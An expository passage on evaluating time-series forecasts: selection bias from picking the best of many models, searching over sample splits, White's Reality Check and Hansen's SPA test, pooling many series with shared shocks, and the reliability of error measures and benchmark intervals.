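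Suppose ten models all have a true RMSE of 10 and independent normal errors. Over twelve test months, the lowest of their ten RMSEs averages about 6.8, so the winner's error looks about a third lower than it really is. The lowest RMSE averages 8.1 with three models and 5.2 with 100. A longer test reduces the gap, and over 60 months the lowest of ten averages 8.6.

*Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) gives a formula for the rough size of the bias in the winner's average loss:

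$$\text{bias} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln M}{T_{\text{eff}}}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the loss in one period, $M$ is the number of models, and $T_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent periods the test is equivalent to. Going from 10 models to 100 raises the bias by only 41%, but halving the bias takes four times as many months. For a twelve-month path from a single origin, $T_{\text{eff}}$ is far below twelve.

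The formula overstates the bias for small searches. For ten models it gives 2.1 standard errors, while the exact average bias for independent normal scores is 1.5. The formula also assumes independent scores, but the models share the test months, so part of their luck cancels when they are compared. If the correlation between the models' scores is 0.9, the bias shrinks by about two thirds.

Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured this effect in their own automatic model-search software, using 513 prediction tasks that were not time series. The software scored dozens of candidates on the test data and reported the best one, which raised its measured accuracy by at most 0.27 percentage points, about a fifth of what the formula predicts. When they corrected the comparison with two rival programs, their software's share of wins fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, but the test-set search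 accounted for only 4.8 points of that drop. Most of the rest was due to the extra computing time their software had been given in the original comparison. Their test sets usually had thousands of rows, though, so scores varied much less by chance than they would on twelve months of data.

According to *Falsifiable Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Forecasting*, a search is also more likely to pick models whose scores vary most from one stretch of history to another. If Model C has a bad month once in 21 months on average, it is no better than the steady Model D in the long run, but 56% of twelve-month tests will contain no bad month. If a forecaster tries ten models like C and their bad months are independent, at least one will almost certainly get through the test without a bad month.

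### Ten models and a random walk

Gogas simulated how often different ways of reporting results lead to a false claim, using 100 data sets for each of four designs. Each data set had 300 monthly observations of a target and five possible predictors, with the last 60 months as the test set. In two designs, the target was a random walk unrelated to the predictors. In the other two, one predictor explained either 5% (the weak signal) or 30% (the strong signal) of the variation in the target's monthly changes. A perfect model would have an RMSE about 2.5% below the naive forecast's for the weak signal and 16% below it for the strong one.

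The software fitted ten models to each data set. The table shows the percentage of data sets in which each rule would lead an analyst to announce a success.

| Rule for announcing a success | Random walk, unrelated predictors | Random walk, random-walk predictors | Weak signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The chosen model's R² is at least 0.5 | 92 | 95 | 100 | 99 |
| The best of ten test scores beats the naive forecast | 32 | 32 | 49 | 87 |
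| The model chosen on training data beats the naive forecast | 25 | 21 | 41 | 81 |
| The same, and the Diebold–Mariano test is significant | 0 | 1 | 5 | 36 |

R², the share of the variation in the test months that the forecasts account for, is useless for a random walk. Each value is close to the one before it, so any model that tracks the level gets a high R² without predicting any of the changes.

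Searching on the test set explains only part of the 32%. Under the third rule, the software chose among the ten models by how well they forecast later parts of the training period, without using the test months. This still produced a false success in 46 of the 200 random-walk data sets, compared with 64 when it chose the model with the best test score. Most of the false successes therefore came from treating any lead as real, however small. With 60 test months, a model slightly worse than the naive forecast often finishes slightly ahead.

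The Diebold–Mariano test removes nearly all of these cases. Because the software chose the model before looking at the test months, the test needs no allowance for the search. Its false alarm rate is even below the intended one, since a model with useless predictors is usually a little worse than the naive forecast, not equal to it. (One of the random-walk designs also has a drift, which a model could in principle learn, but it led to no more false successes than the other.)

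The last two columns show that the rule requiring a significant result often missed the signal. It found the weak signal in 5% of data sets and the strong one in 36%, which fits the earlier calculations about test length.

Gogas then ran the same software on 59 monthly series from the M4 competition, which had a median of 62 test months. Nobody knows which of these successes are false, but the rules still gave very different results.

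| Result (% of series) | One month ahead | Twelve months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The best of ten test scores beats the benchmark | 78 | 68 |
| The model chosen on training data beats the benchmark | 69 | 36 |
| The same, and the lead is significant | 44 | 8 |

The benchmark was the naive forecast or the training average, whichever did better on the training data, and it was nearly always the naive forecast. One month ahead, a quarter of the series had a lead that could easily be due to chance. Twelve months ahead, an analyst who reported the best test score would have claimed success in almost twice as many series as one who chose the model beforehand. Some of the extra successes may come from better models that the training data failed to identify. But a forecaster in December can use only the training data to choose a model, so the 36% success rate from choosing beforehand is a better guide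 to how well the procedure works.

The models were also poorly set up for series that trend, because several of them can't forecast values outside the range they were trained on. When Gogas had them forecast the change in the series instead of its level, the chosen model beat the benchmark one month ahead in 86% of series, and significantly in 51%.

### Moving the split until it works

Researchers can also search over where the test period begins. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, studied a researcher who compares a simple model with one that has an extra, useless predictor. With a single split fixed in advance, a test at the 5% level finds a false improvement 5% of the time. If the researcher tries every split between 10% and 90% of the sample and reports the best result, the rate is 15%. With five useless predictors, it is nearly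 22%.

The mathematics shows why moving the split helps the researcher. In large samples, with one useless predictor, the test statistic behaves like

$$W_{\text{all}} - W_{\text{train}} + \ln\rho$$

where $W_{\text{all}}$ is the ordinary test statistic for the predictor on the whole series, $W_{\text{train}}$ is the same statistic on the training months, and $\rho$ is the share of the series used for training. Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics*, develop this link between held-out tests and ordinary tests of a predictor. Moving the split never changes $W_{\text{all}}$. The researcher is in effect looking for a starting date before which the predictor happened to look weak.

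False findings are most common when the test period is short. Trying only the splits between 80% and 90% of the sample is enough to raise the false alarm rate above 10%. In a 120-month series, those splits test on the last 12 to 24 months. A long test period gives the best chance of detecting a predictor that really helps.

To correct for searching over splits, Hansen and Timmermann compute the p-value at every split and compare the smallest with a stricter threshold. With one extra predictor, it must be below 1.3% to be significant at the 5% level. They applied this to monthly US stock returns from 1926 to 2010. One model used the default spread, the gap in yield between riskier and safer corporate bonds. It looked useful if the test began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s, with p-values below 5% to 10%, but not if it began earlier or later. Its smallest p-value, 3.4%, rises to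 more than 10% after correcting for the search. A model based on dividends had a smallest p-value below 0.1%, which remains significant after the correction.

Researchers can also search over the length of the training window. Inoue and Rossi (2011), in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size*, list published studies whose windows ranged from 42 to 216 observations, usually with results for only one length. A researcher may have tried several lengths and reported the one that worked, or tried only one and missed a real relationship that held for just part of the period. Inoue and Rossi recommend calculating the test for a whole range of windows and using either the largest result or the average, with thresholds that allow for the search. Allowing for a search doesn't always weaken a finding, since the evidence that exchange rate models could forecast became stronger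 when they re-examined the models this way.

A forecaster with one monthly series can avoid most of this by fixing the split with a rule, such as the last 24 complete months, before fitting any model. Hansen and Timmermann point out that even this may not be enough for published research, because researchers can collectively search over splits even if each tries only one.

### From 55 to 34 on the S&P 500

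Sitaula and Opitz studied the combined effect of such practices in *A Methodologically Rigorous Benchmark of Linear Regression, RNN, and LSTM*, using one-day-ahead forecasts of the S&P 500. They trained 24 kinds of neural network 30 times each, from different random starting points. The average RMSE was around 55 index points, and no kind of network averaged less than the naive forecast's 53.16. They estimate that common reporting practices could turn that average of 55 into a reported RMSE of about 34.

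Picking the best run explains little of this. Sitaula and Opitz estimate its effect at 1 to 3 points, which agrees with their data. The lowest of 30 normal draws averages about two standard deviations below the mean, and the standard deviation between runs was 0.5 to 1.4 points for most of their networks. The best of 180 runs of the simplest networks had an RMSE of 52.99, just below the naive forecast, although those networks averaged more than 56. Someone who reported only that run could claim to have beaten the naive forecast.

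Smoothing the target has a much larger effect, 10 to 20 points. Some researchers smooth the price series and then score their forecasts against the smoothed prices instead of the actual ones, which removes part of the daily movement that nobody can predict. If prices follow a random walk and each close is replaced by the average of that day, the day before and the day after, even the naive forecast's RMSE falls by a quarter, from 53 to about 40. At most about a seventh of the 21-point drop therefore comes from choosing the best run, and the smoothed target accounts for the rest. These shares are estimates, since the study's own results tables score every model against actual prices.

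Sitaula and Opitz also criticize papers that leave out the naive forecast. Scoring that forecast against the same smoothed prices would have shown where much of the improvement came from.

### Tests that allow for the search

The simplest correction for a search is to divide the significance threshold by the number of models. With ten models, each one has to pass at 0.5% instead of 5%. For one-month-ahead forecasts over twelve months, that raises the lead a model needs from 2.20 standard errors to 3.50. The correction is stricter than necessary if the models are similar, because ten nearly identical models are hardly more likely than one to produce a win by chance.

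White's Reality Check takes the similarity into account. It tests whether the best model found in a search is really better than a benchmark, such as the naive forecast. It works like this:

1. For each model, subtract its loss from the benchmark's loss in every test month, and average the differences. A positive average means that the model did better.
2. Keep the largest average.
3. Build an artificial test period by drawing blocks of neighboring months at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. Use the same months for every model, so that the models stay as similar as they were.
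4. Recalculate each model's average on the artificial period and subtract its real average. This simulates a world in which every model exactly ties with the benchmark. Keep the largest result.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 about a thousand times. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which the largest result is at least as big as the real one.

The forecaster doesn't have to refit any models, so the test takes little compute even for a large search. But the artificial years contain only months from the test year. If Model C had no bad month in the test year, it has none in any of the thousand artificial years, so the Reality Check can't correct for that luck.

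The test's critics also consider it a serious flaw that adding poor models to the comparison makes it harder for a good one to pass. Hansen (2003), in *Asymptotic Tests of Composite Hypotheses*, shows this effect and advises against using the test in its original form. Suppose a good model beats the benchmark by 10 units of loss with a standard error of 4. Its p-value is about 0.6% when it is tested alone. Now add an erratic model that loses to the benchmark by 100 units with a standard error of 40. Step 4 treats this model as tied with the benchmark, and its noise alone exceeds 10 units in about 40% of the artificial periods. The p-value for the whole comparison therefore rises to about 40%.

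Hansen's test of superior predictive ability, or SPA test, makes two changes. It divides each model's average by its standard error, so an erratic model no longer obscures a steady one. This alone lowers the p-value in the example to about 1.2%. The test also stops treating clearly poor models as equal to the benchmark, which brings the p-value back to about 0.6%. The *Module Reference* for arch, a Python package that includes both tests, calls the SPA test an improved version of the Reality Check.

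In Gogas's simulation, the Reality Check reported no successes in the 400 data sets, even where the signal was strong. The SPA test detected the strong signal in 43% of data sets and the weak one in 9%, with false alarms in 1% and 5% of the random-walk data sets. These results are slightly better than those from choosing one model on the training data and testing it. The simulation also revealed a mistake in Gogas's software. When no model had beaten the benchmark, an earlier version gave the SPA test a p-value near 0 instead of 1, and so reported a success in 22% and 32% of the random-walk data sets. A forecaster can catch this mistake by checking whether any model had a lower loss than the benchmark.

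The Model Confidence Set shows how many of the models could still be the best. It starts with all of them and tests whether they are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, it removes the worst model and tests the rest again, stopping when the test no longer rejects equal accuracy. At a 90% confidence level, the final set should include the best model at least 90% of the time. On the M4 series, an average of 4.6 of the ten models remained for forecasts one month ahead, even with about five years of test data. On US unemployment, all ten remained.

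### Good models that fail the test

People often complain that strict rules reject useful models, and Gogas's simulation partly supports this. With the strong signal, the model chosen on the training data beat the naive forecast in 81 of 100 data sets, but its lead was significant in only 36. A forecaster who kept the naive forecast unless the model's lead was significant would have rejected a model with a lower test error in the other 45 of those 81. Most of those models were probably worth using, because the signal was real.

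The complaint is much weaker when the signal is weak. The chosen model had a higher error than the naive forecast in 59 of 100 data sets, even though one predictor did help to forecast the target. The possible gain was at most 2.5%, and errors in estimating the model cancelled most of it. Rejecting such a model loses little accuracy, and often none.

How strict to be also depends on which mistake is worse. Gogas would rather miss a good model than accept a bad one, because the software is meant for non-specialists who will act on its results. White distinguishes between limiting the chance of announcing even one false winner and limiting how often, on average, a model wrongly passes as better. He chose the first, which is stricter, because the forecaster will use the apparent winner, but he accepts that the choice can be a matter of taste. As with a test of two models, the stricter standard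 suits a researcher announcing a new method better than a shop that can switch back next month.

None of these tests can correct for a search that nobody recorded. Gogas warns that they account for the ten models in one run, but not for the other targets, settings or data sets an analyst then tries until something passes. Scoring choices can also change the winner, as Islam and Mohammed found when they varied only the evaluator's decisions and kept the data and methods fixed. White notes that allowing for other people's searches would require their forecasts as well. An analyst who tries forty versions of a model should therefore save the test forecasts of all forty, because a Reality Check or SPA test on the ten best would ignore the other thirty.

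## Whether many series make up for few months

Correcting for a search makes a forecaster more cautious but adds no evidence. One way to get more evidence without waiting for more months is to test the models on more series. A retailer with thousands of products can test each model on 1,000 of them over twelve months, which gives 12,000 errors per model instead of 12. A one-month stockout of one product then affects only one of those errors.

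Pooling also makes it possible to test forecasts made from a single December origin, which one series can't support. With 1,000 unrelated series, the forecaster can average each model's loss over each twelve-month forecast and compare 1,000 pairs of averages. Armstrong (2001), in *Evaluating Forecasting Methods*, recommends testing methods on a large sample of forecast errors. One comparison cited there, by Schnaars in 1984, covered 98 series of annual consumer product sales. It found that the naive forecast was as accurate as any of the five other methods up to five years ahead, which five test years from one product could not have shown.

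The objection is that the 1,000 products share the same twelve months. A recession or a heat wave affects many of them at once, and if one model happens to forecast better during that event, it will have lower errors on hundreds of series for a single reason.

### How shared months limit the gain

Akgun, Pirotte and colleagues (2020), in *Equal Predictive Ability Tests for Panel Data*, describe the problem with a model of the loss differential. With one shared influence, the differential for series $i$ in month $t$ is

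$$d_{it} = \mu_i + \lambda_i f_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the true average gap between the two models on series $i$, $f_t$ is an event that affects every series in month $t$, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly it affects series $i$, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is everything else. Averaging over more series shrinks the last term toward zero, but the middle term remains unless the effects cancel, as they might if a heat wave favors model A on ice cream and model B on soup.

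In the simplest case, every pair of series has the same correlation, $\rho$, between their differentials in the same month, and the months are independent. If each differential has a standard deviation of $s$, the average over $n$ series and $T$ months has a variance of

$$\frac{s^2}{T}\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right)$$

Adding series reduces only the second term in the brackets. The pool is worth as much as

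$$\frac{nT}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent differentials, which can never exceed $T/\rho$. For twelve test months, the formula gives:

| Correlation between series | 10 series | 100 series | 1,000 series | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 1,200 | 12,000 | none |
| 0.01 | 110 | 603 | 1,092 | 1,200 |
| 0.1 | 63 | 110 | 119 | 120 |
| 0.3 | 32 | 39 | 40 | 40 |

A correlation of 0.1 between series in the same month would be hard to see on a scatter plot. At that level, 12,000 differentials from 1,000 series over 12 months carry as much information as 119 independent ones. Going from 100 series to 1,000 adds the equivalent of nine independent differentials, while a second test year for the original 100 series adds 110.

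That is still about ten times what one series provides, and it can be enough. In the earlier calculation, detecting a 20% lower mean squared error required about 95 independent months if the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.9, and about 370 if it is 0.5. If the better model's true lead is the same in every series, 119 is enough for the first case. With twelve test months, the second case would require a correlation between series below about 0.03, however many series there were.

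The test is affected by correlation between the series' loss differentials, which are the differences between the two models' losses. Sales of two products can move together without harming the test if each event adds the same loss to both models, because the added loss then cancels in the differential. Akgun and colleagues checked whether this happens in real forecasts by comparing the growth forecasts of the OECD and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) for 29 countries from 1998 to 2016, and the IMF's inflation forecasts with a random walk for 127 countries from 1991 to 2019. They found strong evidence of shared shocks in both sets of differentials, so the added losses had not cancelled.

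A forecaster can allow for $\rho$ without estimating it by averaging the differentials over all series within each month and running the Diebold–Mariano test on the twelve monthly averages. A shared shock then shows up as variation between months. Treating the 12,000 differentials as independent when $\rho$ is 0.1 makes the standard error ten times too small, so a lead that seems to be ten standard errors is really one. Averaging by month is not enough, though, if all the forecasts are made from a single December origin and news that arrives later in the year affects all the series.

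Many series compensate better for few test months when they cover different periods. The M-competition's series came from several countries and time spans, so a recession that affected one often didn't affect another. In the M5 competition, all the series had the same 28 test days.

### The measure decides which series count

Depending on the error measure, a handful of series can also determine the rankings in a pool of 1,000. Zellner claimed in 1986 that a Bayesian method was the most accurate in the M-competition because it had the lowest RMSE. But Chatfield's 1988 re-analysis, cited by Armstrong and Collopy, traced the RMSE rankings mainly to five of the 1,001 series.

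If 996 series have errors of about 10 units and five have errors of about 1,000, the five contribute 98% of the squared error, so the pooled RMSE is about as reliable as one from five series. With MAE, the five still contribute a third of the total absolute error, which is why researchers who pool series usually choose a measure without units, such as MASE.

Armstrong and Collopy tested how consistently six error measures rank forecasting methods. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition and divided each set into five subsamples of 18 annual or about 20 quarterly series. Within each subsample, they used each measure to rank the methods, 11 for annual data and 13 for quarterly. For each measure, they then calculated the rank correlation between each pair of subsamples, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. A reliable measure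 should rank the methods in much the same order in every subsample.

| Measure | Average | Annual, 1 ahead | Annual, 6 ahead | Quarterly, 1 ahead | Quarterly, 8 ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of forecasts that beat the naive one | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Median relative error | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Geometric mean relative error | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
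| MAPE | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| RMSE | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.13 |

With 20 series and RMSE, the ranking of methods was close to random. Counting wins over the naive forecast gave the most stable ranking, because each series can add at most one win.

To show what this means in practice, Armstrong and Collopy calculated how many series each measure would need to match the count of wins on 18 annual series, one year ahead. They arrived at 49 for MAPE and 170 for RMSE. These figures are shaky. They come from solving $z = r\sqrt{N-1}$, where $r$ is the rank correlation, with $N$ as the number of series, but in that formula $N$ should be the number of things ranked, which here is the 11 methods. A better tool is the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to predict how much more reliable a test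 becomes when it is $k$ times as long:

$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

One year ahead, the formula gives about 85 series for MAPE and 230 for RMSE. Six years ahead, where RMSE did much better, it gives only about 54 for RMSE. So the ordering of the measures one year ahead is believable, but the exact numbers are not.

A ranking that is reliable across many series can still be the wrong one for the user. Suppose Model C beats Model D in eleven months out of twelve but has a higher RMSE because of one large miss. Over 1,000 such series, counting monthly wins will reliably rank C first, even for a clinic that can't tolerate the large miss.

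Using more series removes some of the disagreement between measures. Their average correlation rose from 0.34 with 18 annual series to 0.68 with 90. Most of the measures converged, and the correlation between the median percentage error and the geometric mean relative error reached 0.97. The count of wins did not converge with the other five measures. Its correlations with them were still between 0.29 and 0.58 with 90 series, probably because it alone ignores the size of the errors, a difference that pooling more series does not remove.

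### Intervals in recent benchmarks

Benchmarks for pretrained forecasting models now pool far more data than the M-competition did, and some include estimates of how uncertain their rankings are. *fev-bench*, mostly by researchers at Amazon, has 100 tasks, each scored by averaging over its series and test windows. To get an interval for the gap between two models, the researchers draw 100 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the gap. They do this 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

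Amazon's own model, Chronos-2, came first, and its lead over every other model held up, but second place was uncertain. TiRex beat a randomly chosen rival on 83.3% of tasks and Google's TimesFM-2.5 on 79.6%, but their intervals overlapped so much that either could be second on a different selection of tasks. Those figures are for forecasts of a range of outcomes. For point forecasts scored by MASE, the order of the two depends on the summary statistic. TiRex won slightly more often, 77.0% against 76.1%, but TimesFM-2.5 had a slightly larger reduction in error relative to the seasonal naive forecast, 30.2% against 30.0%.

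Wen, Gifford and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Generic Transformer*, used a more careful version of this method. They trained a plain Transformer, a standard type of neural network, and tested whether it matched the leading specialized models on two benchmarks, GIFT-Eval (97 test cases) and TIME (98). Many of these cases forecast the same data over short, medium and long horizons, so Wen and colleagues kept them together when resampling. This left 55 independent groups in GIFT-Eval and 50 in TIME.

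One paper compared its plain model with Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and Timer-S1 on GIFT-Eval, using two measures. All six intervals for the ratio of scores included 1, so none of the gaps was distinguishable from chance. The intervals were also narrow. For MASE against Chronos-2, the interval was 0.987 to 1.041, which supports the claim that the plain model is at most about 4% worse. This is better evidence of a near-tie than a large p-value would be.

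On TIME, seven of 14 intervals excluded 1, the value for a tie. A second version of the model, trained on more varied data, beat TimesFM-2.5 by 1.9% on a score for probability forecasts, with an interval from 0.2% to 3.5%, but its 1.0% lead on MASE could have been due to chance. The first version beat Timer-S1 by 4.4% on MASE, with an interval that excluded a tie, but it had been 2% behind Timer-S1 on GIFT-Eval. An interval from one benchmark doesn't account for how the result might change on another.

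### Do the intervals cover the months?

Neither study resamples months, but their intervals still capture part of the luck in which months were tested. If the test year for one dataset happened to favor Chronos-2 and the test year for another happened to favor TiRex, the scores vary more between tasks and the interval widens. Resampling tasks misses luck that many tasks share, such as a pandemic that falls in several test periods. Shared luck can make intervals much too narrow, as the calculation for a single pool of series shows. With 1,000 series, twelve months and a correlation of 0.1, resampling the series would give an interval about a tenth as wide as it should be.

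A benchmark that mixes road traffic, electricity and shop sales from different years should have a much lower correlation between its tasks. But within a dataset, *fev-bench* uses fewer test windows when there are more series, with up to 20 for datasets with fewer than ten series and only one for datasets with more than 2,000. Its monthly version of the M5 sales data has 30,490 series and a single twelve-month window. The M5 data also appear as a weekly and a daily task, and the resampling treats all three as unrelated.

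*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* observes that benchmarks combining series with text typically have fewer than 20 variables, and that model rankings are quite unstable at that size. Its own benchmark has 190 variables, but all series with the same frequency cover the same dates. Many are commodity prices or exchange rates against the US dollar, so a sharp move in the dollar would affect many of them at once.

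One experiment in the paper holds the series fixed and changes the dates. On 120 weekly series of Google search interest, Google's language model Gemini-2.0-Flash had a lower scaled error than TimesFM-2.5 before June 2024 (0.514 against 0.563) but a higher one afterward (0.594 against 0.573). The paper attributes the reversal to the language model having learned about the earlier period during training. This is plausible, since the error of TimesFM-2.5 rose by less than 2% and that of another forecasting model by less than 1%. These small changes favor pooling, because they suggest that an average over 120 series can be fairly steady from one period to the next. But resampling the 120 series within the earlier period would not have revealed the reversal.

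There is little evidence on monthly data. Only eight of the 100 tasks in *fev-bench* are monthly. GIFT-Eval has seven cases that are monthly, quarterly or yearly. Wen and colleagues compared three settings of their model on those seven, but two cases, car parts and US births, dominated the result, and they drew no conclusion from it.

### Using a pooled result for one series

A pooled test estimates the average gap between two models, and the gap on any one series can be quite different. On GIFT-Eval, Chronos-2 had a median MASE rank of third among 14 models, but it ranked sixth or lower in about a quarter of cases and last in at least one.

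Suppose that A beats B by 1 pallet a month on average over many warehouses, and that the true lead varies between warehouses with a standard deviation of 2 pallets. If the leads follow a normal distribution, B is the better model at 31% of the warehouses. A firm that has to run one model everywhere should still choose A. A manager responsible for one warehouse can combine the pooled result with that warehouse's own test months, giving its own result a weight of

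$$w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + s^2/T}$$

where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true lead between warehouses. If the monthly differential has a standard deviation of 10 pallets, twelve months give a weight of 0.32. So if B was ahead by 2 pallets at this warehouse, the best estimate is 0.32 × (−2) + 0.68 × 1, or almost exactly zero. Without the pool, the manager would have picked B on the strength of a lead smaller than its own standard error of 2.9 pallets.

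Pooling many series makes up for few months only if the pooled series resemble the one being forecast. Armstrong criticizes the M-competition for combining monthly, quarterly and annual errors in some of its analyses, which makes it hard for practitioners to relate the results to their own situation. He suggests that someone forecasting car sales in one country could use car sales in other countries as a substitute for missing data. Akgun and colleagues propose a test of whether two forecasters are equally accurate within each of several groups of series, since one forecaster's lead in one group can cancel the other's lead in another and leave the pooled average difference in accuracy near zero.

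Similar series are also the most likely to share shocks. Car sales in twenty countries are more relevant to car sales in another country than soup sales are, but a fuel crisis hits all the car markets in the same month. Choosing more similar series lowers $\tau$ but usually raises $\rho$, so the most relevant pool often has the fewest effectively independent months.
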